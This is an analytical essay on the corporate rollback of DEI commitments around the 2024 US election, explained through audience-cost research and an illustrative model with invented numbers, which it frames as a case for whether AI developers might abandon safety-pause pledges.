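# Corporate reversal of diversity commitments after the 2024 US election, and what it implies for AI safety pauses

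## Diversity pledges and the pressure on them, 2020 to January 2025

Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is the usual American name for company policies that aim to widen recruitment, promotion, purchasing and participation across race, sex and other groups. Many large US companies made public DEI commitments after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020. From mid-2024 many of them withdrew or weakened those commitments, and the pace quickened after Donald Trump, who had campaigned against corporate DEI, won the November 2024 presidential election. Some of the companies that reversed then received government approvals they wanted. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers also make public commitments, including promises to pause work on a model until its safeguards are good enough, and a developer might likewise gain by breaking one if the government favours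 speed. The DEI reversals are a recent, well-documented case for judging that possibility.

### What companies had promised

The most concrete commitments were numerical. A representation goal is the share of jobs, usually senior ones, that a company wants members of some group to hold by a given date. According to ESG Today's *McDonald's Retires DEI Goal Setting*, McDonald's wanted women to hold 45% of its leadership roles worldwide, and people from underrepresented groups 35% of those in the US, by the end of 2025. Companies also set targets for buying from diverse suppliers. McDonald's (2025) said in an open letter that it had met its goal of spending 25% of its US supply budget with diverse-owned businesses three years early.

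Other commitments concerned procedure, such as Meta's "diverse slate approach", which required recruiters to consider a diverse pool of candidates for every open position. This affected who got an interview but did not determine who got the job. Companies also ran training on bias and inclusion, supported staff networks for particular groups and sponsored events such as Pride festivals. Many sent data to outside rankings, especially the Corporate Equality Index, a report card that the Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ+ advocacy group, began more than two decades ago (Bussewitz, 2024). A company can leave such an index by no longer sending data, and most of the reversals of 2024 included that step.

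Boards also tied executives' bonuses to diversity results. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG + Incentives 2023 Report* (2023) reported that 55% of S&P 500 companies (about 500 large US firms) had such a measure in their bonus plans. ISS-Corporate's *The Momentum of DEI Metrics in Incentive Programs* (2024) reported 41% for 2024, though different definitions probably explain part of the gap. ISS-Corporate also found that diversity measures were 7% more likely than financial ones to pay out, which hints that some of the targets were not very demanding.

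### The surge after 2020

Most of the money that companies pledged for racial justice in 2020 and 2021 was lending. *Corporate Americas $50 billion promise to confront racial justice* (2021), a Washington Post analysis republished by The Nation (Thailand), counted $49.5 billion from the 50 largest public companies and their foundations. Of that, $45.2 billion was loans or investments from which the companies could profit, more than half of it mortgages. Grants came to $4.2 billion, of which about $70 million went to organisations working specifically on criminal justice, the issue that had prompted the protests. Una Osili, who leads research on American philanthropy at Indiana University, told the Post that no single body would hold the companies to their pledges.

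The consultancy McKinsey, which counted a much larger group of firms, put pledges between May 2020 and October 2022 at about $340 billion. Sixteen finance companies accounted for 93% of the value added in the last seventeen months of that period. Sixty percent of the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest US companies by revenue, had made no public statement in support of racial justice.

Many more companies wrote about DEI than put money into it. By 2022 more than 90% of the S&P 500 included language about DEI in their Form 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to a New York Times analysis republished in The Spokesman-Review as *How corporate America is backsliding on DEI*. Uber, for instance, had "committed to becoming an anti-racist company". The 90% figure covers both loose statements like Uber's and much firmer commitments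 such as dated targets.

### The 2023 ruling and the first reversals

In June 2023 the Supreme Court, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, ended race-based affirmative action in college admissions. The decision did not concern employers, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already prohibited most hiring and promotion decisions based on race or sex. But the ruling encouraged people who wanted to challenge corporate programmes in court. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate DEI Programs Recoil and Rebrand as Pressure Mounts* (2025) reported that America First Legal, a group led by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, had filed over a dozen lawsuits against companies. Law firms also faced suits over fellowships open only to certain groups.

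Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Leah Malone of Simpson Thacher told Bloomberg Government that courts had shifted some of the legal standards they applied. Ann O'Leary of Jenner & Block, quoted in Axios' *Which companies are rolling back DEI and which are standing firm*, said the ruling had prompted companies to reconsider, but thought the purely legal risk of continuing was low. Most companies did not retreat at once. Of the 233 large companies in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Doing More, Saying Less* (2024), 69% linked executive pay to DEI in 2023, up from 66% in 2022; ten dropped the link and sixteen added one. In 2024, the share of S&P 500 companies with such a link fell by 10%, according to The Conference Board, a business research group.

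Pressure also came from a customer campaign. On June 6, 2024, Robby Starbuck, a music video director who had run unsuccessfully for Congress in Tennessee as a Republican, posted on X that it was time to "expose" Tractor Supply, a chain that sells farm goods mostly to rural customers. He listed its DEI hiring practices, Pride decorations and climate activism, and urged followers to call and email head office and shop elsewhere. On June 27, Tractor Supply announced that it would eliminate its DEI jobs, retire its DEI goals, withdraw its carbon targets and stop sending data to the Human Rights Campaign. Michigan Public's *Tractor Supply slashes its DEI and climate goals* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that the campaign cut the share price by 5% in a month. That figure isn't compared with the wider market, so it is weak evidence of the campaign's effect on the price.

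Starbuck then targeted John Deere, Harley-Davidson, Lowe's and Ford, and each announced changes within weeks. The table lists the main reversals by date, with the reason each company gave.

| Date | Company | What it ended or changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2024 | Tractor Supply | DEI jobs and goals, ranking data, Pride sponsorship | Customers had told it they were disappointed |
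| July 2024 | John Deere | Sponsorship of "social or cultural awareness" events; some training content | Feedback |
| August 19, 2024 | Harley-Davidson | Supplier goals, ranking data, some training | Focus on motorcycling and loyal riders |
| August 2024 | Brown-Forman (Jack Daniel's) | Workforce and supplier targets, ranking data | A changed legal and external landscape |
| August 2024 | Lowe's | Separate staff networks, ranking data, festivals and parades | A review that began after the 2023 ruling |
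| August 28, 2024 | Ford | Ranking data; staff networks opened to everyone | Wide range of beliefs among staff and customers; legal environment |
| November 25, 2024 | Walmart | Racial equity centre, ranking data, race and sex as factors in supplier contracts | Belonging for all staff, customers and suppliers |
| December 16, 2024 | Amazon | "Outdated programs", which it did not name | Focus on programmes with proven outcomes |
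| January 6, 2025 | McDonald's | Representation goals, outside surveys, supplier pledge | An audit, the 2023 ruling, other companies' reviews |
| January 10, 2025 | Meta | Diverse slates, supplier programme, equity training, DEI team | Shifting legal and policy landscape |
| By February 12, 2025 | Google | 2020 goal for leadership diversity | Review under rules for federal contractors |
| By February 12, 2025 | Goldman Sachs | Board diversity rule for companies it took public | Legal developments on board diversity |

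The timing of the reversals limits how much the election can explain. Of the thirteen companies in the Associated Press' *From Google to Goldman Sachs, here are the top U.S. companies backtracking* (2025), which include the retailer Target, six reversed before the vote, four between the vote and the inauguration, and three after Trump had signed his orders on DEI. The list is not a representative sample, and news outlets classify some companies differently. For example, American Airlines appears among the reversals of 2024 in Fox Business' *Is DEI dying?* (2025) but among the defenders of DEI in Axios. Still, the six early companies had to worry about customers and an online campaign, but not yet a new administration. They may have been hedging against a Trump victory, but none of them gave that as a reason.

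It is also uncertain how much credit Starbuck deserves. Harley-Davidson said it had not operated a DEI function since April 2024, about three months before the backlash against it surfaced (HR Dive, 2024). Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told staff that the company had been looking at its policies for a year and had left the outside surveys early in 2024. These dates come from the companies themselves, and a company under attack has reason to present a concession as an old decision. The early retreats were also partial. Deere promised in the same statement, which Western Ag Network reproduced, to keep tracking and advancing the diversity of its workforce.

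### From the election to the inauguration

Walmart is the strongest case for an effect of the election. Only four months before it reversed, the company had announced that it would not change its DEI policies (Wilson, *Walmart backtracks on DEI and LGBTQ initiatives*, 2024). Within three weeks of the vote, it was declining to renew a racial equity centre it had set up in 2020 with a five-year, $100 million commitment. But two other causes were present. Starbuck said he had been in conversation with the company, and a Walmart spokesperson told the Associated Press that changes to the supplier programme had begun in the aftermath of the 2023 ruling (*Walmart becomes latest — and biggest — company to roll back its DEI policies*, 2024).

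Unlike most of the others, McDonald's said it changed course partly because it had compared its approach with that of companies that were re-evaluating theirs. Each reversal made the next one less conspicuous. McDonald's was also a year from the deadline for its leadership goals, and it reported in its letter that just over 30% of its US leaders were from underrepresented groups, short of its 35% target. It kept some commitments, notably annual reporting of the demographics of its board, employees and suppliers.

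In a memo to staff, which Axios (2025) published in full, Meta attributed the changes to recent Supreme Court decisions and to the term "DEI" having become "charged". The court decision that most companies cited was by then eighteen months old, so it cannot by itself explain an announcement ten days before the inauguration. Paul (2025), in *Meta to end diversity programs ahead of Trump inauguration*, reported the changes alongside the company's attempt to mend relations with Trump, who had threatened its chief executive with imprisonment. It is not known how much weight Meta's leaders gave each consideration, but Meta, McDonald's and Amazon all acted before the new administration had issued any order.

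### The executive orders of January 2025

Trump signed two executive orders on DEI in his first two days. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and cannot change what the civil-rights statutes prohibit, so it affects private companies through contracts, grants and enforcement.

Executive Order 14151, the White House's *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (2025), dealt with the government's own programmes. Trump gave agencies sixty days to close DEI offices and positions, cancel "equity-related" grants and contracts, and remove DEI performance requirements for employees, contractors and grantees. Agencies also had to list the contractors who had given them DEI training and the grantees who had received federal money for DEI work since January 2021. The order did not apply to companies that received no federal money.

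On January 21, Trump signed Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025), which went further in two separate parts.

The first part binds companies that do business with the government. Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 of 1965, which required federal contractors to take affirmative action, and let contractors follow the old scheme for another 90 days. He told the Labor Department office that oversees contractors to stop promoting diversity and to stop allowing or encouraging contractors to balance their workforces by race or sex. In every new contract or grant, the recipient must certify that it runs no DEI programme that violates federal anti-discrimination law, and agree that its compliance with those laws is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That word comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover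 money obtained by false statements, so a false certification could be expensive.

The second part covered the private sector at large, under a heading that referred only to "encouraging" companies. The Attorney General had 120 days to write a report naming sectors of concern and "the most egregious and discriminatory DEI practitioners" in each. Every agency was to identify up to nine potential civil investigations of public companies, large non-profits, foundations with at least $500 million in assets, bar and medical associations, or universities with endowments above $1 billion. This part did not require companies without federal contracts to end any diversity practice. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Protects Civil Rights and Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025), described it more strongly, as a direction to take "strong action", including investigations.

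The order applies only to illegal DEI, but it does not define which programmes are illegal. It exempts lawful preferences for veterans and allows contractors to engage in speech protected by the First Amendment. A company could therefore conclude that its programmes were lawful and keep them, but it could not know whether an agency would agree. That uncertainty affected companies well before any enforcement, which began slowly and amid court challenges.

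### The dispute over the programmes themselves

Critics made a legal argument and a moral one. The legal argument, based on Title VII, was that a company that sets a numerical goal by race or sex, and perhaps pays its managers for reaching it, gives them a reason to weigh race or sex in individual decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Diversity Goals Vanish in Wake of Trump EO* (2025) found that more than three-quarters of the companies America First Legal had challenged before the federal employment regulator had hiring targets the group called discriminatory. Craig Leen, an employment lawyer at K&L Gates, told the New York Times that some goals had not reflected the available workforce and so risked working more like quotas. The moral argument, which Trump made in Executive Order 14173, was that nobody should lose an opportunity or carry a stigma because of race or sex. The White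 House added, without citing a study, that DEI creates prejudice instead of reducing it. Starbuck's complaint was more about workplace culture. He told Fortune (2024) that employees should not have to behave a certain way to be acceptable to their employer.

Defenders answered that the programmes changed who had a chance to compete but still chose among candidates on merit. Even while ending its programme, Meta insisted that it had never made decisions based on race or gender. Frank Dobbin, a Harvard sociologist who has studied corporate diversity programmes for decades, told NPR that recruiting at historically Black colleges, mentoring and management training were "just good management" and also opened good jobs to more people. In Reuters' *Automaker Ford to modify diversity policy, internal memo says*, Kelley Robinson, president of the Human Rights Campaign, accused Ford of abandoning a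 financial duty to recruit from the full talent pool. The Legal Defense Fund pointed out in *LDF Condemns Walmart's Decision to Pull Back DEIA Initiatives* (2024) that people of colour make up nearly half of Walmart's workforce.

A fellowship closed to white applicants excludes people, but wider recruiting does not. Whether representation goals do depends on how managers try to meet them. America First Legal's charges most often attacked benefits reserved for particular groups. When it filed complaints against American, Southwest and United Airlines in 2023 and 2024, the Labor Department held a compliance conference and, according to Axios, named no policy that broke the law or needed to change.

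Some observers thought the companies had never been deeply committed either way. Ranjay Gulati of Harvard Business School told the New York Times that DEI was one of the management fashions that firms adopt for legitimacy, never fully carry out, and drop when they go out of style. Jon Solorzano, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins who advises companies on DEI, said the speed of the retreat had led many people to question how credible the commitments had been.

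## How a change of audience alters the cost of breaking a promise

A company that makes a public commitment gives people grounds for complaint if it later breaks it. Political scientists have studied the penalty for breaking public commitments for about thirty years, mostly in the case of leaders who threaten another country with force and then back down. They call this penalty an audience cost. Their work helps explain the DEI reversals because it separates anger at a broken promise from approval or disapproval of the promise itself.

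### Why a public threat can bind a leader

The theory began with *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), which models an international crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment the leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could bind a leader. Suppose a piece of territory is worth 40 to her and winning it in a war would mean losses worth 60. Fighting would leave her 20 worse off, so if she has said nothing in public, she lets the territory go. Now suppose she has promised on television to defend it, and voters would punish a retreat with a loss worth 30. Retreating would now leave her worse off than fighting, so she fights. A rival who understands her position has good reason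 to give way before a war starts.

Public threats can therefore help a leader in two ways, according to the summary of Fearon's argument in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011). A threat is evidence to the rival that she is willing to fight, because a leader who did not mean to fight would be reluctant to risk the cost of backing down. It can also give her a new motive to fight. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier compared this tactic to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. If both leaders commit themselves this way before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that the stakes alone would not have justified.

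Fearon defined audience cost narrowly, as the additional loss a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. It excludes the loss of whatever was in dispute, which she would suffer by conceding even if she had never made a threat. Similarly, if a company ends a mentoring scheme, employees who valued it would mind even if the company had never promised to keep it, and breaking such a promise gives them a second grievance.

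Researchers disagree about why audiences punish broken threats. Voters may think the leader has damaged the country's credibility, or they may see the retreat as a sign of general incompetence. Acharya and Grillo suggest in *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs* that a challenge raises voters' expectations of what they will get, so backing down feels like a loss even if they end up where they started. Slantchev (2006) argues in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* that the cost of backing down depends on what citizens can learn about a policy's quality from the political opposition and the media, both of which may mislead them.

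Information matters just as much for companies. Few shoppers read a retailer's diversity policy, and Robby Starbuck's campaigns worked largely by telling them about it. News coverage of a reversal likewise informs people who supported the policy. A company that quietly deletes a paragraph from its annual report will probably face less backlash than one that announces the change, because fewer people find out.

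### Survey experiments on broken threats

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises. Leaders who expect heavy punishment will avoid backing down, so the retreats historians can study are mostly those for which leaders expected little punishment. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) describes a conventional wisdom that this makes the costs impossible to measure, and some researchers call them the "dark matter" of political science. The DEI reversals present the same difficulty, because the companies that withdrew commitments were probably those that expected to lose least. Their experience may understate how much a reversal would have hurt the companies that kept their commitments.

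*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used experiments in public opinion surveys to measure how much approval a president loses by making an empty threat. It randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a story about an invented foreign crisis. In one version the president stays out, and in another he threatens to use force and then does not. The United States stays out of the fight in both, so the difference in approval between the two groups measures the audience cost of the empty threat. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions, and they rose with the level of escalation. They were especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over policy.

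This was the first direct evidence for the theory, but Tomz did not compare the political damage from breaking a threat with the damage from carrying it out. A threat binds a leader only if breaking it does more damage. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made this criticism and ran two large experiments that measured presidential approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. The same comparison applies to a company. Even if customers dislike a reversal, the company may still be better off reversing if other people would punish it more for keeping its commitment.

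Survey experiments may also exaggerate audience costs. Respondents read a short story in which little happens besides the broken threat, whereas voters in a real crisis hear about much else. Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and four colleagues (2023) replicated and extended a range of survey experiments, varying how much background the story gave. They found that more detail weakened the effects, but that openly presenting the situation as hypothetical made no substantive difference. The experiments are therefore better evidence that audience costs exist than of how large they are in practice.

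There is doubt about whether reputation explains why audiences punish broken commitments. Tomz had preliminary evidence that citizens punish empty threats because they care about their country's standing abroad. If that were the whole reason, Americans should not mind when a foreign leader backs down. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly told some respondents that the leader was the US president and others that the leader came from a named foreign state. Respondents disapproved of backing down in both cases. This suggests that people dislike a broken commitment even when nobody made it on their behalf, or perhaps that they infer something about the leader's character. Similarly, a company that drops its DEI programmes might lose some respect even among people who never wanted them.

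### The objection that such costs are small

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, among them Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They gave four reasons. Leaders avoid making threats so clear that they could not back down. The public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. People who worry about national honour do so whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat. And the authoritarian governments being threatened do not reason about democratic voters in the way the theory requires.

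The second reason matters most for companies. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs did appear in a few crises, but there the public was already hawkish and had pressed the leader to make the threat, so it is hard to say whether voters were punishing the broken word or the soft policy. Historical cases cannot rule out large audience costs, because leaders who fear them may avoid bluffing. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think the main reason is that an empty threat is bad policy.

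They also describe how leaders can avoid punishment for backing down. A leader can claim that the rival's action was not of the kind the threat covered, that concessions elsewhere made action unnecessary, or that some minor measure, such as an Olympic boycott, had already carried out the threat. These claims are easier to make if the original threat was vague. In an experiment that supports this point, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) found that people punish leaders more for backing down from explicit threats than from ambiguous ones. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites their study in a discussion of nuclear threats. The political scientist Scott Sagan had argued that even ambiguous nuclear threats can make it hard for a leader to back down.

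Corporate commitments also varied in how easily they could be checked. Nobody could have shown on a given date that Uber had failed to become "an anti-racist company", but McDonald's leadership goals had percentages and a deadline, so anyone could compare them with the company's own figures. A precise goal is therefore more embarrassing to miss, which gives a company a reason to retire it before the deadline. Withdrawing the goal during a general review may look better than reporting a failure.

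### Punishment for the position and punishment for the inconsistency

Tomz's design compares a president who stays out of a crisis with one who threatens force and backs down. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that the second president both threatened force and broke his word, and that some people will dislike him for the threat alone. They call the penalty for making the threat a belligerence cost and distinguish it from the traditional cost of being inconsistent.

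To separate the effect of making a threat from the effect of breaking it, a researcher needs a third president, who makes a threat and keeps to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of respondents approve of the president who stays out, 50% approve of the one who keeps to his threat, and 42% approve of the one who backs down. The usual comparison, between staying out and backing down, gives an audience cost of 18 points. But 10 of those points come from making the threat, and only 8 from going back on it. A researcher who attributed all 18 to inconsistency would estimate its effect at more than twice its actual size.

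Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people punish leaders for inconsistency, and that the balance between punishment for making a threat and for backing down varies considerably with the leader's constituency. Survey experiments on reputation similarly find that hawks worry about inconsistency damaging their country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about damage from belligerence and intervention. Hawkish supporters therefore punish a leader mostly for backing down, while dovish supporters object largely to the threat itself and may punish the leader little for dropping it.

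*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012) examines, for international agreements, whether an audience cares more about consistency between words and deeds or about the policy itself. Much of the argument about corporate reversals depends on the same question. When a company drops its DEI goals, a customer who liked them has reason to be annoyed at both the broken promise and the change in policy, while a customer who disliked them has reason to be annoyed at the broken promise but pleased with the new policy.

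The parallel is limited because a belligerence cost is a penalty for having taken a position, and a leader who abandons the position may not escape it. Critics of DEI could still see a company that once favoured it as an opponent, and the government could investigate past programmes. A company gains from a reversal only to the extent that the audience rewards its current policy.

### Excuses

People judge inconsistency less harshly when there is a good reason for changing course. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that leaders can reduce public disapproval for backing down by pointing to new information. This is plausible outside politics too, since most people don't think badly of someone who cancels a picnic because of the weather.

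*Backing Out Or Backing In?* (2015) compared how respondents judged a president who failed to carry out a military threat and one who intervened after promising to stay out. They punished both, but punished the empty threat more. Citing new information also reduced the punishment more for the president who backed out of a threat than for the one who went to war. Dropping a DEI programme resembles backing out, because the company had promised to do something and stopped. An AI developer that dropped a safety pause would be doing something it had promised not to do, which is closer to backing in. The analogy is loose, since the asymmetry may have more to do with war than with promises in general.

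Excuses can help even a polarising leader. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a study of how Americans would judge Trump for making threats and backing down, found that respondents disapproved of the retreat whatever their party, and that he could reduce their disapproval by appealing to the national interest.

The legal reasons that companies gave for their DEI reversals made their own views harder to infer. *Justifying Dissent* explains that people voice a stigmatised opinion more readily when they can cite a study that supports it, because listeners can then no longer be sure that prejudice is the real motive. In the same way, "the legal landscape has changed" allows an employee who supports DEI to believe that the company still does too. The company may sincerely fear a lawsuit, but one that wanted to end its programmes anyway could give the same reason, so the stated reason is weak evidence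 of motive.

### A simple model of a corporate reversal

These findings suggest a way of adding up the consequences of a reversal. The model that follows is an illustration built for this purpose; it does not come from the literature, and its numbers are invented. The gain from reversing is the sum, over all the company's audiences, of

w × (p − c)

Here w is the audience's power over the company, which can be thought of as the most it could add to or subtract from the company's value, in millions of dollars. The policy reaction, p, is positive if the audience wants the commitment gone and negative if it wants the commitment kept. The inconsistency cost, c, is the penalty for breaking the promise, whatever the audience thinks of the promise itself. Both p and c are fractions of the audience's power, so a p of −0.2 means the audience uses a fifth of its power against the company because it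 dislikes the new policy. The company compares this sum with zero, what it gets by leaving the commitment alone.

Suppose a company's customers mildly favour its DEI commitment and its employees favour it more strongly. Before an election, the government has little power over the company and no view on the commitment. Afterwards, it has a lot of power, perhaps because the company needs its approval for a deal, and it wants the company to drop the commitment.

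| Audience | Power (w) | Policy reaction (p) | Inconsistency cost (c) | w × (p − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −5 |
| Employees | 20 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −6 |
| Government before the election | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government after the election | 60 | 0.5 | 0 | +30 |

A reversal would have left the company 11 worse off before the election but would leave it 19 better off afterwards. Customers and employees are just as annoyed about the broken promise as they would have been before. The company reverses because it now has an audience that will reward the change.

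Customers and employees together impose a loss of 11, so a reversal benefits the company only when the government's power multiplied by its policy reaction exceeds 11. If the policy reaction is 0.5, the government's power must exceed 22. If its power is 60, a policy reaction of about 0.18 is enough. If its power had stayed at 10, even the strongest possible policy reaction, 1, would have produced a gain of only 10. An unfriendly government with little power over a company does not give it enough reason to reverse, so the model predicts that reversals driven by the election will be concentrated among companies that need something from Washington.

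Inconsistency costs make up 4.5 of the total of 11, with 2.5 from customers and 2 from employees. The other 6.5 is the policy reaction. After the election, the company gains 23.5 before inconsistency costs, so customers and employees would have to mind the broken promise more than five times as much for those costs alone to deter it. This result depends on the chosen numbers, but it shows how an audience cost can be real and still not change the decision.

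The example assumes that the government's inconsistency cost is zero, which the evidence only partly supports. Snyder and Borghard found that dovish publics did not punish leaders for dropping threats, which suggests that an audience that is glad to see a commitment dropped will overlook the inconsistency. But in the experiment with foreign leaders, Americans disapproved of leaders who had never promised them anything. Officials might also doubt that a company that changed its position so quickly would keep to the new one. The government's inconsistency cost would have to reach about 0.32 to cancel the gain, meaning that its distrust would offset most of its satisfaction.

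A company can also gain from a reversal when the government plays no part. Suppose a retailer has many conservative customers who have just learned of its DEI policy, and their policy reaction is +0.2. With the same power and inconsistency cost as before, reversing gains the company 7.5 from these customers. It still loses 6 from its employees, for a net gain of 1.5. This is roughly the position Tractor Supply described when it said that customers were disappointed, and it fits the six reversals that came before the election. The relevant change in those cases was in what customers knew.

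Audiences influence one another, for example when unhappy employees talk to journalists whose articles customers read, and the model's simple sum does not capture that. The model also treats the government as a single audience, although a company may face a friendly White House and a hostile state attorney general. Finally, it leaves out the fact that a company acts on what it expects its audiences to do, and those expectations can be wrong.

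### When the old audience may come back

A company that pleases one administration may have to deal with a different one four years later. A second period, given the same weight as the first, can represent this. Assume that the policy reaction continues as long as the commitment is absent, while people punish the inconsistency only once, when the company breaks its word. Let q be the company's estimate of the probability that the next government will be as powerful as the present one and want the commitment back just as strongly, so that its policy reaction to the absence is −0.5.

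If the present government stays in office and continues to reward the company, the second period is worth 23.5. If a pro-DEI government replaces it, the company loses 30 with the government and 6.5 with its customers and employees, a total of 36.5. Adding the 19 from the first period gives an expected gain of

19 + 23.5 × (1 − q) − 36.5 × q = 42.5 − 60q

which falls to zero when q is about 0.71. The company should reverse unless it thinks a hostile successor is more than 71% likely.

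The result changes if the government rewards the company only once, as with approval of a deal. The company then loses 6.5 in the second period if the government stays the same and 36.5 if it changes. Its expected gain is 12.5 − 30q, where q is the probability of a change, so the break-even probability drops to about 42%. Such a company has more reason to worry about the next election, although the deal may be valuable enough to outweigh that risk.

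To deter a reversal, a future government must be willing to punish companies for the commitments they dropped. It is not enough for the old audience to regain its former position. In the first example, the government before the election was indifferent to DEI. If the next one is indifferent too, the company still gains 12.5 by reversing, even if the change of government is certain.

The company might also make its promise again. If everyone believed the second promise, the company would avoid the loss of 36.5 and lose only, say, another 4.5 for being inconsistent again. Reversing would then be worthwhile whatever the value of q. So the prospect of the old audience's return restrains a company only if people remember the first reversal and discount the new promise. Experiments on politicians who change their position have mostly found that people rate them significantly worse, which indicates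 some memory over the length of a survey. But these experiments provide little evidence on whether people would still hold a reversal against a company after four years.

The second period is also further away, and the executives who make the decision may have left by then. Both considerations reduce the weight of the later loss, which favours reversing the commitment.

### Why companies moved together

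Companies announced many of their DEI reversals within a few months of one another. One explanation is that people learn from an election how common an opinion is. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) argued that Trump's rise made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public because they learned that others held them too, though their own convictions need not have changed. Similarly, an executive who had privately doubted DEI, or who had assumed that nearly all customers supported it, could have learned from the 2024 result that opposition was more common than they had thought.

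This would matter most if executives had misjudged opinion beforehand, and some evidence suggests that people in authority do misjudge it. Kertzer and four colleagues (2026) compared seven paired surveys, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites systematically thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Partisans also tend to overestimate how harshly their own side will treat them for changing their minds. Neither finding concerns company directors, but both make it plausible that firms in 2020 overestimated the penalty for saying nothing, and that firms in 2024 either overestimated or underestimated it.

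The 2024 election was a crude measure of public opinion on DEI. Trump won with slightly less than half of the popular vote, and his voters had many other reasons for choosing him, so a company that read the result as a general rejection of DEI could easily have been wrong about its own customers. The result was much clearer evidence of who would control federal agencies. Companies knew this more than two months before the new administration took office, so a reversal soon after the vote could have been a response to either a perceived public rejection of DEI or the coming change in government.

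When one company breaks a promise, it can become easier for others to do the same. The first attracts most of the attention, and later ones get less coverage. Customers also have less scope to punish later companies, since it is harder to find a competitor that has kept its promise. Suppose that a second company faces the same customers and employees as the one in the example, but that the government's power over it is only 20. The government's reward is then worth 10, and a reversal would leave the company 1 worse off, so it keeps its promise. If earlier reversals by other companies halve the inconsistency cost from 4.5 to 2.25, reversing would instead leave it 1.25 better off. The company now reverses, which slightly lowers the inconsistency cost for the next one.

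In this way a few companies with a lot at stake in Washington could set off reversals by others with much less. McDonald's cited other companies' reviews as one of its reasons, which gives the idea some support. But companies that act at the same time may each be responding to the same event. Many had the same 2023 ruling to consider, and several probably took advice from the same law firms. Showing that companies were following one another would require cases in which the pressure on a company stayed constant and only its competitors' behaviour changed.

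### Promises that cost little to make

A rival explanation gives audiences a much smaller role. On this view, companies gave up nothing by making many of their DEI commitments in 2020, when nearly everyone they dealt with approved, so they lost nothing by dropping them when the mood changed. Economists call statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up "cheap talk". Listeners can learn little about the speaker's intentions from such a statement, because an insincere speaker could make it just as easily. Listeners who understood this would not have relied on the promise and would not feel betrayed when the company dropped it.

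In the model, customers and employees have a policy reaction and an inconsistency cost close to zero for a promise of this kind. The loss of 11 almost disappears, so nearly any reward is enough to cause a reversal, such as one from a government with a power of 10 and a policy reaction of 0.1. A reversal would then be poor evidence that the new administration had exerted strong pressure, since slight pressure would have had the same result.

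Several facts fit this explanation. Most of the money companies pledged after George Floyd's murder was lending they could profit from, and much of the language in annual reports was too vague to enforce. Snyder and Borghard argue that the public cannot hold a speaker fully accountable for a sufficiently vague threat, and the same applies to these corporate statements.

Some diversity commitments were expensive or had real effects, such as Walmart's racial equity centre and Meta's diverse slates. Breaking a promise can also do harm even if making it cost the company little. If Acharya and Grillo are right that people judge outcomes against what they have come to expect, an employee who believed and relied on a free promise will still be disappointed when the company withdraws it.

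The two explanations predict that companies would drop different things. If most commitments were cheap talk, companies should have dropped slogans and general statements first and been more likely to keep programmes they had spent money on. If companies were responding mainly to legal and political pressure, they should have abandoned numerical goals and programmes reserved for particular groups, which were the easiest targets for a lawsuit, even after spending heavily on them. They might also have changed their vocabulary while keeping much of the work, because wording is the quickest thing for an unfriendly official to find.

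## What companies dropped: words, targets and programmes

A company can delete the word "diversity" from its annual report without ending its mentoring scheme, or vice versa. Most of the evidence on the DEI reversals concerns documents, because public companies have to publish annual reports and deletions from them are much easier to count than changes to programmes. For the programmes themselves, researchers rely mainly on what employees and executives tell them.

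### Words in annual reports

Mentions of "DEI" in major filings by S&P 500 companies fell 68% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to The Conference Board's *DEI in Transition* (2025), as reported by Fortune (2025). This figure doesn't show how many companies used the term less. A similar drop could result if every company cut its mentions by about two-thirds, or if about two-thirds of companies stopped using the term and the rest changed nothing.

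The Conference Board also compared the 10-Ks of the 100 largest companies with those of the year before, though its figures cover only the 81 that had filed in both years by mid-July 2025. Of these, 53% had made material changes to the wording or structure of their DEI disclosures. A third had stopped using "equity", 16% had removed a separate DEI section and 10% no longer mentioned a DEI council or task force, though they may still have one. Only 11% had dropped the acronym "DEI". Changes were more common among information technology companies (78%) than health care companies (31%), but each of those shares is probably based on only a dozen or so firms.

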